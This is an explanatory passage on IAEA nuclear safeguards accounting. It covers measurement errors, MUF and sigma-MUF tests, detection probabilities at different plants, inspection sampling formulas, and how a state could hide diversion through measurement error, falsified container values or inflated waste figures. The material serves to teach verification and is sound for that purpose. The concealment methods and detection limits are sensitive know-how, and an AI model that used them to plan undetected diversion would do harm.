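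The enrichment plant books a decrease of 1,500 kg and the fuel plant books an increase of 1,500 kg. The fuel plant has to use the shipper's figure, even if it intends to make its own measurement. If it later weighs and samples the contents and finds only 1,498.8 kg of uranium, it leaves the receipt unchanged and adds a separate entry for the shipper/receiver difference. This is the shipper's value minus the receiver's, or 1.2 kg, and a positive difference reduces the account. The plant dates the entry to the day it established the difference, which can be months after the cylinder arrived.

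This procedure separates disagreements between two plants from MUF, which concerns a single area. A loss in transit would not affect the material balance at either plant, because the fuel plant would record it as a shipper/receiver difference. National authorities therefore need to set limits for these differences and investigate any that exceed them. The pattern of differences matters as well as their size. The difference here includes only 54 g of uranium-235, but if a fuel plant received 200 such cylinders a year and each was short by the same amount, the total would be 10.8 kg, about a seventh of a significant quantity. Random errors would fall on both sides of zero and mostly cancel out, so a steady shortfall suggests a badly calibrated instrument or theft.

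The IAEA also checks each export that one state reports against the imports reported by the receiving state, a process it calls transit matching. Matching is easier if the receiver keeps the shipper's batch name or, if it changes the name, reports both. It is harder when one country writes batch names in Cyrillic and the other in Latin letters, or when a plant uses a cylinder's number as the batch name and the same cylinder comes back later with different contents. Nuclear-weapon states might not report an import in time for a match. If the material will not be under IAEA safeguards in the receiving country, the exporter has to arrange for that country to confirm its arrival within three months.

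An unmatched shipment is usually a paperwork problem. But a cylinder like this one contains most of a significant quantity, so the IAEA can't assume the cause is paperwork.

### From the fuel plant to the spent fuel pond

The fuel plant moves the uranium from its feed store to its process area. The two are separate MBAs, so the move requires another shipment and another receipt. The plant converts the hexafluoride to oxide and makes three fuel assemblies, each with 460 kg of uranium. Another 1.8 kg ends up in waste, which the plant measures and discards. The remaining 117 kg is in the process area as powder, pellets and scrap, where staff should find it at the next stocktaking.

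The three assemblies then go to the product store and on to a reactor, also in country B. The reactor operator accepts the fuel plant's figures, because measuring the uranium again would mean taking the assemblies apart. While the fuel is in the core, it loses uranium and gains plutonium every day, but the operator records these changes only when the assemblies come out a few years later. The operator then books the total change as "nuclear loss" of uranium and "nuclear production" of plutonium.

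The table shows the entries in kilograms, with typical values for the spent fuel.

| Area | Entry | Uranium | Uranium-235 | Plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plant | Export | −1,500.0 | −67.500 | |
| Fuel plant, feed store | Import, at shipper's value | +1,500.0 | +67.500 | |
| Fuel plant, feed store | Shipper/receiver difference | −1.2 | −0.054 | |
| Fuel plant, feed store | Shipment to process area | −1,498.8 | −67.446 | |
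| Fuel plant, process area | Receipt from feed store | +1,498.8 | +67.446 | |
| Fuel plant, process area | Measured discard | −1.8 | −0.081 | |
| Fuel plant, process area | Shipment of three assemblies to product store | −1,380.0 | −62.100 | |
| Fuel plant, product store | Receipt, then shipment to reactor | +1,380.0, then −1,380.0 | +62.100, then −62.100 | |
| Reactor | Receipt | +1,380.0 | +62.100 | |
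| Reactor | Nuclear loss | −87.0 | −51.600 | |
| Reactor | Nuclear production | | | +13.8 |
| Reactor | Balance in the spent fuel pond | 1,293.0 | 10.500 | 13.8 |

The account has lost 87 kg of uranium and gained only 13.8 kg of plutonium. Most of the difference has turned into fission products, which are not nuclear material for safeguards purposes, so they do not appear in the books. The remaining uranium contains 0.8% uranium-235, slightly more than natural uranium, so it stays in the enriched account. In a heavy-water reactor, natural uranium fuel comes out depleted, so the operator also has to record a change of category.

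The new plutonium amounts to 1.7 significant quantities. The operator calculates this figure from the reactor's power history with a computer program, and nobody has measured it. The report still gives the basis for the figure as "measured", because the IAEA code for the basis indicates only which MBA determined the amount. If the program were wrong by 5%, the operator of the reactor in the first section, which discharges about 200 kg of plutonium a year, would misstate its production by 10 kg a year. The error would probably be discovered only if a reprocessing plant dissolved the fuel and measured the plutonium. The main protection is that inspectors can count the assemblies as long as the fuel is intact.

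The amount of plutonium also changes while the fuel is in the pond. About an eighth of the plutonium is plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium in 14 years, reducing the original 13.8 kg by nearly 0.9 kg. The operator records this as another nuclear loss, typically when the fuel is shipped.

### Errors in the reports

Most of the mistakes the IAEA guide covers are clerical. One operator reported the weight of several drums of nuclear material without subtracting the weight of the drums, and noticed only months later. Typing errors are another source of mistakes, and the guide seems to contain some. Its sample coded report gives the uranium in a batch of spent fuel as 163,257 g in the list of data and 163,275 g in the finished code, and the uranium-235 as 1,306 g in the list and 1,396 g in the code.

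Rounding causes smaller discrepancies. For instance, operators account for natural uranium in kilograms and enriched uranium in grams. An operator who blends 0.114 kg of natural uranium into enriched uranium must add 114 g to the enriched account, not the zero that rounding to whole kilograms would give. The IAEA allows separate entries for rounding, but recommends that plants and governments use the same number of decimal places.

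Fuel that goes back into the reactor can cause a larger error. In the guide's example, an assembly contains 1,310 g of plutonium after its first period in the core and 1,560 g after its second. Under one of the two permitted methods, the operator cancels the first entry when the assembly returns to the core and books the full 1,560 g after the second period. If the operator forgot to cancel the first entry, the books would show 2,870 g. At the next stocktaking, the list of assemblies would show 1,560 g, and the reactor would have a MUF of 1,310 g. A reactor handles only sealed items, so its MUF should normally be zero and the mistake would be easy to notice.

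Other mistakes show up in similar ways. The opening stock for one year may differ from the closing stock of the year before, the book inventory may be negative, or the IAEA's half-yearly statement may disagree with the state's own records. Uranium recorded in the wrong category is harder to deal with. An operator who discovers that a batch recorded as natural uranium is enriched may not use the entry for a change of category, because no process has changed the material. The difference goes into material unaccounted for (MUF), which then appears in both the natural and enriched uranium accounts.

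States correct a mistake by sending a new entry that refers to the old one, and the IAEA keeps a record of both. Corrections take more work once the accounting period has closed. Suppose a plant starts with 250 kg, reports a shipment of 100 kg and later finds that it was 105 kg. If the period is still open, the plant only has to correct the shipment, and the book inventory falls from 150 kg to 145 kg. If the period has closed, it also has to correct the stock list and the material balance report, and the opening stock for the next period changes too. If the operator corrects only the shipment, the reports will be inconsistent, and the IAEA can see this from the reports without visiting the plant.

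## Measuring the material and closing the balance

Most figures in the accounting records come from measurements, and the size of the measurement errors determines how large a loss must be before anyone can tell it from an ordinary discrepancy.

### Weighing, sampling and analysis

For most bulk material, the operator needs three numbers: the weight of the compound, the share of that weight that is uranium or plutonium, and the mix of isotopes. For the cylinder of uranium hexafluoride that the fuel plant bought in the previous section's example, staff weigh the full cylinder and subtract the weight of the empty one, which leaves 2,219 kg of hexafluoride. A laboratory finds that 67.6% of this is uranium and 4.5% of the uranium is uranium-235. The cylinder therefore contains 2,219 × 0.676 = 1,500 kg of uranium and 1,500 × 0.045 = 67.5 kg of uranium-235.

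A reprocessing plant handles its plutonium in solution, so its operator measures the solution's volume. Instruments record the pressure at different depths in a calibrated tank, which gives the level and density of the liquid. The operator then multiplies the volume by the concentration of plutonium in a sample to get the mass of plutonium.

A sample of 5 to 10 g represents more than two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride in a cylinder, so it is reliable only if the contents are the same throughout. Fuel pellets are so uniform that sampling adds an error of only about 0.05%. Dirty scrap, which contains a lot of impurities, varies so much from place to place that the sampling error is typically around 10%, and a more precise laboratory instrument does not reduce it.

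Destructive analysis covers laboratory methods that consume or alter the sample. For a pure uranium compound, the simplest is gravimetry, in which the analyst heats the sample until it becomes an oxide of exactly known uranium content, then weighs it. In titration, the analyst measures how much reagent of known strength is needed to complete a reaction. The IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria titrates samples of about 40 mg of uranium. A mass spectrometer, which separates ions by mass, then measures the proportions of the isotopes.

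Spent fuel solution is too radioactive and impure for simple weighing, so laboratories use isotope dilution. Suppose a sample contains an unknown amount of plutonium with almost no plutonium-244. The analyst mixes in exactly 1 mg of plutonium-244 and finds four atoms of ordinary plutonium for each atom of the tracer. The sample must have held about 4 mg. Once the tracer has mixed in, losing some of the sample doesn't affect the result, because the ratio stays the same.

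### Measuring through the container

Destructive analysis is accurate but slow, because somebody has to take a sample, ship it and dissolve it. Non-destructive assay measures the radiation from a sealed container, often within minutes.

Each isotope emits gamma rays of characteristic energies. Uranium-235 emits a strong one at 186 keV, but uranium is so dense that it absorbs most of its own radiation, and a detector beside a large cylinder picks up gamma rays only from the outermost layer. The strength of the signal therefore depends on the enrichment of that layer, not on how much uranium is behind it. An inspector can use gamma rays to determine that a cylinder contains uranium enriched to 4.5%, but still needs a scale to find out how much uranium it holds.

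Neutrons travel through dense material more easily than gamma rays do. Plutonium-240 nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, each releasing several neutrons almost at the same moment. Other processes release neutrons one at a time. A coincidence counter picks out the neutrons that arrive together, and their rate indicates the amount of plutonium-240. A gamma measurement of the isotopes then allows the inspector to calculate the total plutonium. Uranium rarely splits on its own, so the instrument used for it contains a small neutron source that makes some of the uranium-235 split. Plutonium also gives off heat, which a calorimeter can measure.

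### What accuracy to expect

The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) gives a benchmark for each method, which is the error that a typical plant laboratory or inspector should achieve under normal conditions. These values are not legal limits, and the best laboratories do better. The agency estimates most of them from more than 30 years of data on items that both operators and inspectors measured, and outside experts review the results. It published the first set in 1993 and used to revise them about every ten years. Krzysztoszek, Berlizov and colleagues (2024), in *International Target Values*, describe a new system of continuous review, in which the agency can change a value whenever needed.

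The table gives a selection, as percentages of the measured amount. Each figure is one standard deviation, so about two thirds of results should be at least that close to the true value.

| Measurement | Random error | Systematic error | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a large container on a platform scale | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Volume in a well-calibrated accounting tank | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
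| Uranium content of a pure compound, by gravimetry | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Enrichment of low enriched hexafluoride, by mass spectrometry | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Plutonium in spent fuel solution, by isotope dilution | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Plutonium oxide in a can, by neutrons | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Fresh low enriched fuel assembly, by neutrons | 4 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Enrichment of low enriched hexafluoride through the cylinder wall, by gamma rays | 5 | 2 | 5.4 |
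| Plutonium in a waste drum, by neutrons | 10 | 5 | 11.2 |

For the cylinder above, the laboratory route gives a combined error of about 0.17%, or 0.11 kg of uranium-235. A gamma measurement through the steel wall could be wrong by 5.4%, or 3.6 kg. Operators therefore base their accounts on weighing and laboratory analysis wherever they can, and use non-destructive assay mostly for waste, finished items and quick checks.

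The list has no values yet for gamma measurements of hold-up, the uranium left in ventilation ducts and process equipment. Operators mostly estimate hold-up with models of each piece of equipment, and the IAEA glossary warns that these estimates are less certain than ordinary accounting measurements. Some material, such as plutonium plated onto the walls of fixed pipes, may come out only when the plant is dismantled.

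### Why repetition cures only random error

Random error makes some measurements too high and others too low, so much of it cancels when an analyst averages repeated measurements. Systematic error stays the same each time. If a scale reads 0.05% too high because of a bad calibration, the average of a thousand weighings will also be 0.05% too high.

The same applies when an operator adds up many different items. For n similar items, the error of the total follows from

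(error of total)² = n × (random error per item)² + (n × systematic error per item)²

so the random part grows with the square root of n, and the systematic part grows with n itself.

The fuel plant from the previous section buys 200 cylinders a year. For each cylinder, the target values imply a random error of about 95 g of uranium-235 and a systematic error of about 58 g. Over 200 cylinders, the random errors come to 95 g × √200 = 1.3 kg. If the plant keeps the same calibration all year, the systematic errors grow in proportion to the number of cylinders and come to 11.7 kg, nearly nine times as much.

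The steady shortfall in that example, 10.8 kg a year, is eight times the random error of the total, so chance can't plausibly explain it. A calibration error of ordinary size would explain it, even before allowing for errors at the enrichment plant that shipped the cylinders. Repeating the measurements with the same instruments won't show whether those instruments are wrong, so the receiving plant needs to measure a reference material, a standard whose content is already known from an independent chain of measurements.

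Calibrating with reference materials lets the operator correct for some systematic error, but a residual bias of unknown size always remains. Many systematic errors are temporary. One that lasts only until the next calibration behaves like a random error over a longer period, so a plant can reduce its yearly error by recalibrating more often. The gain is limited if every calibration uses the same reference material or the same flawed procedure.

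### The balance equation

At the end of each material balance period, the operator takes stock and calculates the material unaccounted for:

MUF = (beginning inventory + increases − decreases) − ending inventory

The part in brackets is the book inventory. A positive MUF is an apparent loss, and a negative one is an apparent gain. An apparent gain can occur, for instance, when staff clean out equipment and recover material that an earlier stocktaking missed.

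The process area of the fuel plant received 1,498.8 kg of uranium from the cylinder, shipped 1,380.0 kg in three fuel assemblies and discarded 1.8 kg as waste. Suppose it was empty at the start, and staff find 116.2 kg at the stocktaking. Then

MUF = (0 + 1,498.8 − 1,381.8) − 116.2 = 0.8 kg

of uranium, including about 36 g of uranium-235.

At an item facility, MUF should be exactly zero, because the operator uses the same figure for an assembly when it arrives, when staff count it and when it leaves. If that figure is wrong, the error cancels out of the balance.

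At a bulk facility, uranium that went in as hexafluoride comes out as pellets, scrap and dust in filters, and the operator has to measure each of these separately. Each measurement has a different error, so the errors don't cancel and MUF is almost never zero. A bulk plant that always reported a MUF of zero would be suspicious. The IAEA accounting handbook compares nuclear material accounting with financial accounting but warns of vast differences between the two. Surely one of them is that ending the day 0.1% short would be a serious problem for a bank, while a 0.1% shortfall is a good result for a fuel plant.

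### How the errors combine

Whether 0.8 kg is a worrying amount depends on how much MUF measurement error alone would produce. Sigma-MUF, the standard deviation of MUF, is the answer. If the errors in the four parts of the balance are independent, their squares add up:

(sigma-MUF)² = (error of beginning inventory)² + (error of increases)² + (error of decreases)² + (error of ending inventory)²

The next table does this for the process area, using the target values where they exist and an assumed error of 10% for waste.

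| Entry | Uranium (kg) | Relative error | Error (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received from feed store | 1,498.8 | 0.11% | 1.7 |
| Shipped in fuel assemblies | 1,380.0 | 0.10% | 1.4 |
| Discarded as waste | 1.8 | 10% | 0.2 |
| In stock, powder and pellets | 106.2 | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| In stock, dirty scrap | 10.0 | 10% | 1.0 |
| Sigma-MUF | | | 2.4 |

The MUF of 0.8 kg is a third of sigma-MUF, so it gives no reason to suspect a loss. The 10 kg of dirty scrap contributes an error of 1.0 kg, not much less than the 1.4 kg from 1,380 kg of finished fuel. An operator can therefore improve the balance by recycling or cleaning up the scrap before taking stock. Weighing uranium on the same scale on the way in and on the way out also helps, because much of the scale's systematic error then cancels. Less error cancels in a reprocessing plant, which uses different methods to measure spent fuel solution at the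 start of the process and pure plutonium at the end.

To judge whole plants, the IAEA publishes expected values for the relative error of a balance, which it calls international standards of accountancy.

| Type of plant | Expected relative error of the balance |
|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.002 |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.003 |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.005 |
| Uranium at a reprocessing plant | 0.008 |
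| Plutonium at a reprocessing plant | 0.010 |
| Separate scrap store | 0.04 |
| Separate waste store | 0.25 |

The glossary describes the values in the table as relative standard deviations associated with closing a balance, but doesn't state which quantity they are relative to. For a plant that processes many times its stock in a year, most of the error comes from the flows, so yearly throughput is the sensible base, and sigma-MUF is roughly the throughput multiplied by the value in the table. For a scrap or waste store where little moves, the stock is the better base. Using throughput would underestimate the error for a plant with a low throughput and a large stock.

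The values also reflect what plants could achieve in the 1970s. The IAEA has never revised them, although it says in its report on target values that they can still serve as overall limits for a balance.

### Testing for a loss

The test starts by assuming that nothing is missing. MUF should then vary around zero, usually following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of sigma-MUF. The IAEA chooses a threshold that measurement error alone would rarely exceed, and investigates if MUF is above it. The glossary mentions thresholds of two or three sigma-MUF, on either side of zero if the test is for gains as well as losses.

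The false alarm probability determines the threshold. In a test for losses alone, the glossary's example probability of 1% gives a threshold of 2.33 × sigma-MUF. For the process area, that is 5.7 kg of uranium, about seven times the actual MUF.

If a quantity M really is missing, MUF varies around M instead of zero. The chance that it exceeds the threshold is

detection probability = Φ(M / sigma-MUF − 2.33)

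where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than x standard deviations above its average. If M equals the threshold, the detection probability is 50%. To raise it to 95%, M has to be 3.97 times sigma-MUF.

A lower threshold would catch more real losses but lead to more investigations of plants where nothing is missing. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an inspectorate that closes 200 balances a year would expect two false alarms. Investigating each one means checking records, measuring stock again and questioning staff. According to the 1985 IAEA booklet, these investigations clear up most alarms, so the rate of false accusations is far below the false-alarm rate of the statistical test.

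The result also depends on who estimates sigma-MUF. A state that exaggerates its measurement errors gets a higher threshold and can remove more material without exceeding it. The IAEA therefore estimates the errors itself, using its own and the operator's measurements, and compares its estimates with the expected values.

A state can divert material without falsifying any records if sigma-MUF is large enough to hide the loss. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF. The state may also inflate figures that inspectors haven't checked, such as the amount discarded as waste, to bring MUF back towards zero. Detecting this falsification requires other checks, because a test of MUF alone uses the operator's figures without verifying them.

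### Three plants

The table applies the expected values to three plants. The small reprocessing plant handles 200 kg of plutonium a year, as much as the reactor in the first section discharges. The fuel plant handles 20 tonnes of uranium-235 a year, enough for about 22 such reactors. The large reprocessing plant, described in the first section, handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year.

| | Small reprocessing plant | Uranium fuel plant | Large reprocessing plant |
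|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly throughput | 200 kg of plutonium | 20 t of uranium-235 | 8 t of plutonium |
| Expected relative error | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Sigma-MUF | 2 kg | 60 kg | 80 kg |
| Threshold at 1% false alarms | 4.7 kg | 140 kg | 186 kg |
| One significant quantity | 8 kg | 75 kg | 8 kg |
| Chance of detecting its loss | 95% | 14% | 1.3% |
| Loss detected 95% of the time | 8 kg | 238 kg | 318 kg |

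At the small reprocessing plant, the method provides the detection that the agreements call for. A loss of 8 kg is four times sigma-MUF, and the test detects it 95% of the time. The plant's throughput is about at the limit, however, because any more would push the detection probability below 95%. For uranium-235, the corresponding limits are about 6.3 tonnes a year at a fuel plant and 9.4 tonnes at an enrichment plant, if throughput means the feed. A plant of either type at its limit could supply about seven of the reactors in the first section.

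The fuel plant would have a 14% chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity of uranium. Raising the false alarm probability to 5% would increase that chance to 35%. The low chance of detection is less alarming because a state would have to enrich the uranium further before it could make a weapon.

At the large reprocessing plant, the annual test is nearly useless for detecting the loss of a single significant quantity. It signals a loss 1.3% of the time when 8 kg is missing and 1.0% when nothing is. The test would have a 95% chance of detecting a loss only if a state took about 318 kg, or 40 significant quantities. Accepting a 5% false alarm probability would raise the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss to only 6%.

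Modern instruments improve on this, but not by enough to detect a loss of 8 kg reliably. Suppose the large plant receives its plutonium in 200 tanks a year, each containing 40 kg. The current target values for volume, sampling and isotope dilution imply a random error of about 0.36% and a systematic error of 0.3% per tank. Over the year, the random errors partly cancel, leaving about 2 kg, while the systematic errors add up to 24 kg. Sigma-MUF would be about 25 kg instead of 80 kg, including a smaller error for the finished product but leaving out scrap, waste and hold-up. The chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg would still be only about 2%.

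Monthly recalibration would bring sigma-MUF down to about 7 kg if each calibration left a new and independent error. That is probably the best case, and the test would still miss the loss about nine times out of ten. But some real plants have reported losses that measurement error could not explain.

### Adding up several years

Cumulative MUF is the sum of the MUFs for several successive periods in the same area. It can reveal a small loss that repeats. The ending inventory of one year is the beginning inventory of the next, so when the MUFs are added together, every stocktaking except the first and the last drops out:

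cumulative MUF = first inventory + all increases − all decreases − last inventory

An error in an intermediate stocktaking therefore shifts MUF between one year and the next without changing the total. The IAEA looks at the trend as well as the sum, because MUF that is positive year after year probably has an underlying cause, even if no single year's figure exceeds the threshold.

Suppose a state removes 2 kg a year for four years from the small reprocessing plant. Each year's loss equals one sigma-MUF, and the annual test has only a 9% chance of detecting it. Over four years the loss totals 8 kg. If the errors in each year are independent, the standard deviation of the total is 4 kg, and the chance of detection rises to 37%. If the plant makes the same calibration error every year, the standard deviation grows as fast as the loss, to 8 kg, and the chance stays at 9%. Even if the loss is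 detected, this could happen up to four years after the first removal.

### Balancing more often

An annual balance can't meet a one-month deadline for plutonium, and it accumulates a year's measurement errors. An operator could close the balance more often, but an ordinary stocktaking requires a plant to stop and move as much material as possible into tanks and containers where staff can measure it. No large reprocessing plant could afford to do that every week.

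Near-real-time accountancy lets the IAEA close a balance and verify the stock without shutting down the plant. The operator records every item and transfer, with the uncertainty of each measurement, and sends the records to the IAEA almost immediately. When the operator cannot measure the material inside a piece of equipment, it estimates the amount with a documented method and states the uncertainty.

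This helps a great deal against abrupt diversion. At the large reprocessing plant, a 1% error on the weekly flow of 154 kg is only 1.5 kg. If nothing else were uncertain, a loss of 8 kg in one week would be more than five times sigma-MUF, and the test would almost certainly catch it.

Uncertainty about the stock inside the equipment reduces this gain. Suppose the stock is 200 kg, and each estimate of it has an independent error of 1%, or 2 kg. The balance uses one estimate from the beginning of the week and one from the end, and their errors don't shrink when the balance period does. Sigma-MUF for the week is then √(1.5² + 2² + 2²) = 3.2 kg, and the chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg is 56%. Beyond a certain point, nearly all of sigma-MUF comes from the stock estimates, so closing the balance more often barely reduces it.

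More frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If each of 52 independent weekly tests has a 1% false alarm probability, a plant with no diversion has a 41% chance of at least one alarm a year. To keep the yearly probability at 1%, the IAEA would have to raise the weekly threshold from 2.33 to about 3.55 times sigma-MUF. The chance of detecting the abrupt loss would then fall to about 14%. That is still eleven times the annual test's chance, and the alarm would come within days instead of up to a year later.

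More frequent balances help much less against protracted diversion, such as the theft of 155 g a week described in the first section. A weekly test with a sigma-MUF of 3.2 kg and a false alarm probability of 1% has a 1.1% chance of signalling a loss in any given week. Adding up the weekly balances doesn't help, because the intermediate stocks cancel and the total is the annual MUF again. If the 1% error on the flow is systematic, the total still has a standard deviation of 80 kg.

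A constant small theft looks the same in the books as a constant small calibration error. If the instruments at the plant's input read 0.1% too high, the books will show 154 g more plutonium entering each week than really does, and this plutonium will seem to be missing at the stocktaking. The figures will be the same if the instruments are correct and somebody removes 0.1% of the plutonium. No statistical test can separate the two cases from these figures alone, however many balances the operator closes.

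After a few years of weekly balances, the IAEA can estimate the plant's usual bias and look for a change. A theft that began later would appear as a small shift, and with enough weeks of data the random errors might average out enough to show it. But a worn instrument can cause the same shift. And if the state has been taking plutonium since the plant opened, the estimate of the usual bias already includes the theft. To uncover it, the IAEA would need a measurement that doesn't share the operator's errors, such as an independent calibration of the input tank.

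## Checking the operator's figures by sampling, seals and cameras

A material balance compares the operator's books with the operator's own stocktaking, so it closes if both are false in the same way. Suppose a plant stores 400 containers of plutonium oxide, each holding 2 kg of plutonium, and the state takes away four of them, which is one significant quantity. If staff still list all 400 at the stocktaking, the books and the stock list both show 800 kg, and the material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero. Better instruments would not change this, so somebody independent has to go into the store and check the containers.

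### Ways to hide a loss

The IAEA glossary names three methods of concealment. One, described in the previous section, is diversion into MUF, in which the records are not falsified and measurement error hides the missing material.

A state can divert material into shipper/receiver differences by removing some of it during a transfer between two accounting areas, so that the receiving plant records the shortfall as a disagreement between two sets of instruments. The 200 cylinders of uranium that each arrived 54 g short of uranium-235 would fit this pattern. The IAEA tests these differences, singly and added up over several periods, against the two plants' measurement errors.

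In diversion into D, the state takes material without changing the declared contents of the containers, so the records become false. The four missing containers are an example. MUF and the shipper/receiver differences can all be zero, so inspectors can find the loss only by measuring the containers. The IAEA calculates the statistic D from those measurements.

Inflated waste figures can bring MUF back towards zero, and are an example of what the glossary calls "MUF tuners". Entries for nuclear loss and corrections to the accounts can do the same if nobody verifies them. False entries are easier to hide in waste figures because even a properly made neutron measurement of a waste drum is typically off by about 11%.

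An operator who falsifies records usually has to deceive inspectors physically as well. The 1985 IAEA booklet lists dummy fuel assemblies, material borrowed from another plant for the day of the inspection, and invented problems that keep inspectors out of a room. The operator of a power reactor could also produce unrecorded plutonium by putting uranium rods into the guide tubes of ordinary fuel assemblies.

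### What kind of measurement finds the loss

A defect is a significant gap between an item's declared contents and what inspectors measure. The IAEA distinguishes three sizes of defect. The error ranges in the table come from Nuclear Engineering International.

| Defect | What the state has taken | Example for a 2 kg container | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | All or most of the contents | An empty can or a dummy | A quick yes-or-no test for radiation |
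| Partial | A fraction of the contents | 1 kg missing | Neutron or gamma measurement of the amount, with an error of 1 to 10% |
| Bias | A small fraction | 20 g missing | Weighing, sampling and laboratory analysis, with an error of 0.1 to 1% |

The yes-or-no test can be very simple. Used fuel makes the water of a storage pond glow blue, an effect called Cerenkov radiation, and an inspector looking down through an image intensifier can tell whether an assembly is real used fuel. To find a partial defect, the IAEA can use a ring of gamma detectors that maps an assembly's individual rods and can reveal a single missing one.

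### How many containers to check

Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything, and the IAEA's template agreement, INFCIRC/153, tells the agency to use random sampling to save money. The IAEA sorts items into groups with similar contents and calculates a sample for each group:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

Here n is the number of items to check and N is the number in the group. β is the chance the IAEA accepts of missing the diversion, so 1 − β is the detection probability it wants. D, here a count and not the statistic above, is the smallest number of items the state would have to empty to get the target amount M. It equals M/x, rounded up, where x is the average content of one item.

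If inspectors choose n of N containers at random, each container has a 1 − n/N chance of not being checked. The chance that they miss all D empty containers is about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

For the plutonium store, N is 400 and D is 8 / 2 = 4. For a detection probability of 90%, β is 0.1 and 0.1^(1/4) is 0.562, so n = 400 × 0.438 = 175.1, which rounds up to 176 containers. That is nearly three times the 64 checks needed for 50%, which the 2022 glossary calls the medium level. A probability of 20% takes 22 checks.

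The sample also grows with the stock. If the store held 800 containers, inspectors would need 351 checks for the same 90%, because the same four containers are harder to find in a larger store. An opinion pollster, who is estimating a share, can use about the same sample for a city as for a whole country. In a pond with 1,000 used fuel assemblies, where two missing assemblies make a significant quantity, inspectors would have to test 684. The same arithmetic applies to any stock of countable objects, including AI chips, which a later section covers.

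The formula assumes that a check always detects an empty container. If the instrument missed one in five empty containers, the 176 checks would give a detection probability of about 82% instead of 90%. The sample must also be unpredictable, so inspectors should choose the containers only after the operator has handed over the stock list.

### Taking a little from every container

A state that expects inspectors to look for empty containers can take less material from each container. It then has to tamper with more containers to collect 8 kg, so inspectors are more likely to pick one of them but less likely to notice that anything is wrong with it. The table gives the number of checks needed for a 90% chance of picking at least one tampered container.

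| Taken from each container | Containers affected | Containers to check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kg (all) | 4 | 176 |
| 1 kg (half) | 8 | 101 |
| 100 g (5%) | 80 | 12 |
| 20 g (1%) | 400 | 3 |

The IAEA therefore combines methods in what it calls a nested sampling plan, to minimize the number of the most precise measurements. Suppose a quick radiation test detects only the loss of more than half a container's contents, and a neutron counter with an error of 1.1% reliably detects a loss of 5% or more. Inspectors would test 176 containers with the quick method, measure 101 of these in the neutron counter, and send samples from 12 of the 101 to a laboratory. If a state took just under half the contents of each container it tampered with, the quick test would miss the loss but the neutron counter would probably detect it. If it took just under 5%, the laboratory would probably detect the loss.

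### Comparing the two sets of figures

For each item they measure, inspectors subtract their own value from the operator's declared value to get the operator–inspector difference. If the operator declares 2,000 g and the neutron counter measures 1,900 g, the difference is 5%, about four and a half times the counter's error, and the IAEA would investigate that container. If the state has taken 20 g from every container, the typical difference is 1%, smaller than the counter's error, so hardly any container would stand out on its own.

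The D statistic helps here because it projects the differences in the sample onto the whole group. An average difference of 1% in a store of 800 kg becomes 8 kg. Whether the IAEA can distinguish these 8 kg from measurement error depends mostly on systematic error, which doesn't shrink as inspectors measure more containers. With the earlier target values for neutron counting (1% random and 0.5% systematic), and an error of 0.2% of each kind for the operator's laboratory, 101 neutron measurements would give D a standard deviation of 4.4 kg. At a false alarm probability of 1%, the chance of detecting the loss would be 31%. Twelve laboratory analyses as accurate as the operator's would reduce the standard deviation to 2.4 kg and raise the chance of detection to 86%. Analysing all 400 containers would raise it only to about 89%. An honest operator with a badly calibrated instrument would also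 produce a steady difference.

A state might also split the loss. Suppose it takes 8 kg from the small reprocessing plant of the previous section, where sigma-MUF is 2 kg, and lets 4 kg appear as MUF while hiding the other 4 kg behind false container values. The MUF test would then have a 37% chance of signalling a loss, compared with 95% if all 8 kg appeared in MUF. To counter this, the IAEA calculates the inspector's estimate of MUF:

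inspector's MUF = MUF − D

For this purpose, D is the sum of the differences in all four parts of the balance, with the same signs as in the balance equation. The operator has overstated the closing stock by 4 kg. Closing stock is subtracted in the balance, so D is −4 kg and the inspector's MUF is 4 − (−4) = 8 kg. This estimate includes the whole loss, however the state has divided it between the operator's MUF and falsified figures.

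But inspectors often use less accurate methods than the operator, so the estimate has a larger uncertainty. If the standard deviation were 3 kg, the chance of detecting the 8 kg would be 63%. Where inspectors have measured nothing in a group of items, the IAEA uses the operator's figure, so a false value there stays in the result. The estimate is useful only when inspectors have measured most of the important groups.

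### An inspection at the stocktaking

The main inspection of the year is the physical inventory verification, which takes place during the operator's stocktaking or soon after it. Inspectors begin with any questions left open from the last visit. They then check the accounting records for gaps and arithmetic mistakes, and compare them with the operating records and the state's reports. At a reactor, for example, they can check whether the plutonium in the books agrees with the power the reactor has produced. They update the book inventory from the last verified figure to the date of the inspection to work out how much material they should find.

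The operator gives inspectors a list of every item, arranged by location. They count the items, compare identification numbers with the list, and draw random samples. They run radiation tests on sealed items. For bulk material, they also weigh containers and take samples for analysis. Seals or cameras cover the parts of the store they have finished, so that nobody can move a counted container to an unchecked shelf unnoticed.

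Inspectors also check the operator's measuring system. They watch staff calibrate the instruments, and may ask them to measure a standard whose content the IAEA knows. A plant could pass this test and still falsify its records, but the results help the agency estimate the operator's measurement errors for itself.

The IAEA first sends the state a statement of what inspectors did and found. After evaluating the balance period, it sends a second statement with its conclusions, including the MUF for each accounting area. If the IAEA isn't satisfied with the figures, it asks the state to find the cause and correct it.

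In 1985 the IAEA planned five to eight person-days for this inspection at a typical light-water reactor. A visit by one inspector on one day counts as a person-day, whether it lasts eight hours or only the twenty minutes needed to change a camera's film, so person-days are a poor guide to how much material inspectors measured.

### Inspections between stocktakings

Inspectors carry out interim inspections to meet the deadlines for detecting diversion. They verify all or part of the stock without closing the material balance, for example once a month at a plutonium store.

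These inspections and the yearly verification are routine inspections, by far the most common type. The IAEA uses ad hoc inspections to check a state's first declaration of its material, later changes to it, and international transfers. If the agency finds the state's information inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection, which may include places beyond those agreed.

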